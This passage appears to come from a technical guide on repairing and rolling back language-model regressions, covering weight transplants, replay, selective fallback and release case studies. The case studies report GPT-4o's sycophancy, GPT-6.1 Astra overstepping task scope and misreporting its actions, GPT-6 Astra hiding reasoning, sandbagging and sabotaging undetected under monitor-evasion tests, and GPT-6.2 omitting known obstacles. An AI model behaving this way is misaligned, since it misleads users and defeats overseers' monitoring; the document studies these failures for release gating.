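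Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, copied selected weight matrices from one model into another rather than changing every weight, as averaging does. They suggest this as a quick form of rollback when an update has damaged a single skill. To choose the matrices, they ran both models on the same mathematics problems and recorded the average size of each matrix's output in the attention and feed-forward layers. They then ranked the matrices by how much this average differed between the models and copied the top ones from the better model into the worse one, with no further training.

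One pair was Phi-3-mini and its successor, Phi-3.5-mini. With answers limited to 128 tokens, the older model solved 15 of 50 problems and the newer one solved 8. Phi-3.5-mini solved 13 after Yoon and colleagues copied 64 matrices into it from Phi-3-mini.

This is weak evidence for a repair method. The researchers tried transplanting five different numbers of matrices and reported the best score on the same 50 problems they used to compare them, which favours lucky results. Phi-3-mini has only 128 matrices of this kind, so the transplant replaced half of them. Every test was in mathematics, so the results do not show whether the newer model kept its other abilities.

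The regression may also have been an artefact of the token limit. With a limit of 512 tokens, the newer model solved 20 problems and the older one 18. Perhaps the newer model wrote longer solutions, which the shorter limit cut off. In a second pair of models, the gap at 512 tokens was much larger (15 problems against 3), and the transplant closed only a third of it.

### Training again

When none of this works, the developer can repeat the round with different data. Replaying old data has the best record of the training repairs. Mixing in pretraining text removed most of InstructGPT's losses, and adding samples from earlier rounds addressed Llama 2's decline in rhyming. The replayed data should cover the lost skill broadly. Training on the failed test questions would raise the score without showing that the skill has returned, as happened with the Llama model that was trained on its own medical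 mistakes.

Developers who use reinforcement learning can also strengthen the KL penalty. In theory, the best model under a penalty of strength $\beta$ is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best model answers correctly 93% of the time with $\beta = 0.25$, but only 65% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$. A stronger penalty therefore reduces the intended gain even if training works perfectly.

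The formula also implies that two answers with the same reward keep their relative frequency, so an ideal run would not reduce the variety of correct solutions, though real runs only approximate this. The evidence for stronger penalties is mixed. A stronger penalty did not fix InstructGPT's regressions, and in the experiments on learning new facts, a penalty preserved mathematical ability much better in the smaller Qwen model than in the larger one. Replay is usually the better method to try first.

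### Sending risky requests to the old model

A candidate may be better overall and still fail on requests that the old model handles well. The developer can then use selective fallback, which means keeping both models running and sending only the risky requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this as a proof of concept on three of the updates they had searched for signals that predict negative flips. They ranked requests by such a signal and sent the riskiest 10% to the old model.

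Each request sent back can repair a negative flip or undo a positive one:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{\text{negative flips repaired} - \text{positive flips lost}}{\text{number of requests}}$$

The table shows the results for signals that compare the two versions. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Update and test | Negative flips repaired | Positive flips lost | Change in accuracy |
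|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, HumanEval | 5 of 17 | 2 | +1.8 points |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, MBPP | 8 of 26 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen 2 to Qwen 2.5, GSM8K | 12 of 45 | 16 | −0.3 points |

Only the Gemma update gained. Its five repairs and two losses give an exact one-sided p-value of 0.23. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance would probably do worse. For example, the new model's confidence would have caught 18 of the 45 flips on GSM8K but none of the 17 on HumanEval.

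Selective fallback also takes more compute. For the Gemma update, the old model had to write its own answer to every request to produce the signal, including the 90% that stayed with the new model. In the other two cases, the old model only had to score the new model's answer. But the new model has to finish that answer before the software can decide whether to discard it, so users wait longer.

If the loss is confined to a recognisable kind of request, such as legal questions or questions in Korean, it may be enough to send all requests of that kind to the old model. The developer can estimate the effect of this simpler rule from the retention suite, without predicting individual flips.

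### GPT-4o: a rollback after release

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o by the spring of 2025. For each, it typically tested many small changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

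Suppose, for example, that the main reward favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and two new rewards each favour the flattering answer by 0.6 points. Adding either new reward alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.4 points, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. Testing the changes separately would not reveal the problem.

The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI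 released the model on the basis of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of ratings OpenAI had just used to train the model. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, even if its answers aren't good for the user.

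The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm quickly because it required no new weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

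OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the update to be subtle. It promised to describe even small updates and their known limitations in future.

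The promise about qualitative evidence is the hardest to turn into a gate. One workable version lets any expert tester send a candidate to review and requires a written reason for releasing it over an objection. This would cause more false alarms, but the April update shows that testers can notice a problem that no existing measurement detects.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a cancellation before release

Seventeen months later, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was due to launch in October and was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human assistance. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other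 on reporting the actions it took (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

Overstepping authority and failing to report it are worse together than separately. Users can often reverse an unauthorized action if the model reports it accurately, but if the model leaves it out, they may not find out until the damage is done. A gate that evaluates each test separately would miss this combined risk, which is a good reason to have a reviewer look at the whole pattern of warnings.

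GPT-6 Astra was also a demanding reference model. OpenAI had reported that it was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting restrictions and reporting its work honestly. A candidate could have lost much of that improvement and still looked acceptable next to Sol. Comparing the candidate with the best model accepted so far made the decline visible.

Cancelling the new model before release was much simpler than rolling back GPT-4o. GPT-6 Astra could stay in service, so OpenAI lost the new model's improvements but had no harm to users to undo.

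### Releases that went ahead despite a known loss

OpenAI may release a model even if it has become worse in some respect. When it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

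OpenAI noted that these findings came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate restrictions overall. It also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of Astra with tools. This is a reasonable case for release, but the monitors depend partly on the model's written reasoning, which had become less revealing. Because a loss of monitorability also weakens later checks, the permitted drop should be smaller than for an ordinary skill.

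GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had also seen them become easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering dangerous requests. It responded by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz describes as a partial remedy.

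Honest reporting was also one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 had fallen short. The card's main findings do not explain what OpenAI changed after cancelling that release, or why a decline in honest reporting stopped one release but not the next. The later decline may have been smaller. The dangerous combination may also have been absent, because the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of agentic work.

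Monitorability is a clearer example of accumulating losses. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests. Each comparison used a recent predecessor. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra directly with GPT-5.6 Sol would show the total loss, which developers need to know when deciding how much more to accept.

### What is public about the thresholds

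OpenAI has described some of its safety thresholds in words. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Such thresholds concern dangerous abilities a model has gained, not useful ones it has lost. Reaching one doesn't always prevent a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level with stronger safeguards.

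The public evidence on regressions consists mostly of individual decisions. Anthropic withdrew a line from Claude Code's system prompt after linking it to a 3% drop on one evaluation, so a loss of that size can be enough to reverse a change. But the limit can't be inferred from that decision, or from the statement that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar". The clearest numerical rules come from smaller projects such as Pioneer Agent, which sets a limit of two lost answers.

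Without a published margin, outsiders can't tell whether a developer applied the same standard to two models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the cancellation but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The GPT-4o case supports part of this argument, because the company that wanted to release the update also decided how much weight to give the warnings. If developers published the margin before testing, outsiders could at least see when a developer made an exception, although this would not settle who should decide.

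### What a rollback cannot undo

A developer can replace a model on its own servers but not one that people have downloaded. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model for the second time in four weeks to run more safety tests. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* explains that nobody can retract such weights after release. Missing a regression therefore does more harm in an open-weight model, so the gate should be stricter. In the earlier example, the developer discarded candidates with more than a 10% chance of damage. If the loss from a miss were ten times as large, that limit would fall to about 1%.

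A rollback also does not remove the text that the faulty model wrote. Suppose a developer collects 200,000 training examples for the next round, and the faulty model wrote 20,000 of them. If each example carries a record of which model wrote it, the developer can remove those 20,000. Otherwise, the developer must either train on the faulty model's examples or discard far more data than necessary. Notes about users that a product stores between conversations also remain after a rollback. Any that the faulty model wrote need checking too, because OpenAI had seen cases in which such memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

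A successor model already in training may have inherited the fault. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of its models' habit of mentioning goblins, so OpenAI removed the faulty reward too late to help that model. The developer can restart the successor from a checkpoint that predates the bad data, or finish the run and try to repair the result. The later the developer finds the fault, the more computing time a restart wastes, which is another reason to test the training data before a round begins.

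Finally, users may have acted on the faulty model's answers. Restoring the old GPT-4o could not reverse impulsive decisions that the flattering version had encouraged. If the model works with tools, the developer may also need to check its logs for deleted files, sent messages or changed settings.

### What to save for a rollback

The old weights are not enough to restore the old behaviour. Anthropic's problems with Claude Code in April 2026 came from a system prompt and from software that cleared old reasoning, not from training. A developer therefore needs to save each accepted model together with everything that affects its answers or would be needed to repeat its tests:

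| What to save | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Weights, tokenizer and prompt format | Together they determine how the model reads and continues a text |
| System prompts, tool definitions and safety filters | A change in any of them can cause or hide a regression |
| Sampling settings, reasoning effort and serving software | They can change scores even when the weights stay the same |
| Checkpoints with the optimiser's state | Training can resume from before the fault |
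| Training data, code and reward models | The developer can repeat the round with one change |
| The author of every model-written example | The developer can remove a faulty model's output |
| Test questions, scorers and saved answers | Old and new results remain comparable |

These parts have to share a version number, because mixing versions produces an untested combination. For example, a system prompt written to suppress flattery in a faulty model may make the previous model needlessly cold. A prompt that mentions a new tool may cause errors in a model that has never used it.

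Before each release, the developer can restore the previous version on a small share of traffic and run the retention suite on it. If the scores differ from the saved ones by more than chance would explain, the saved version is missing something, and the developer can look for it while the current model still works.
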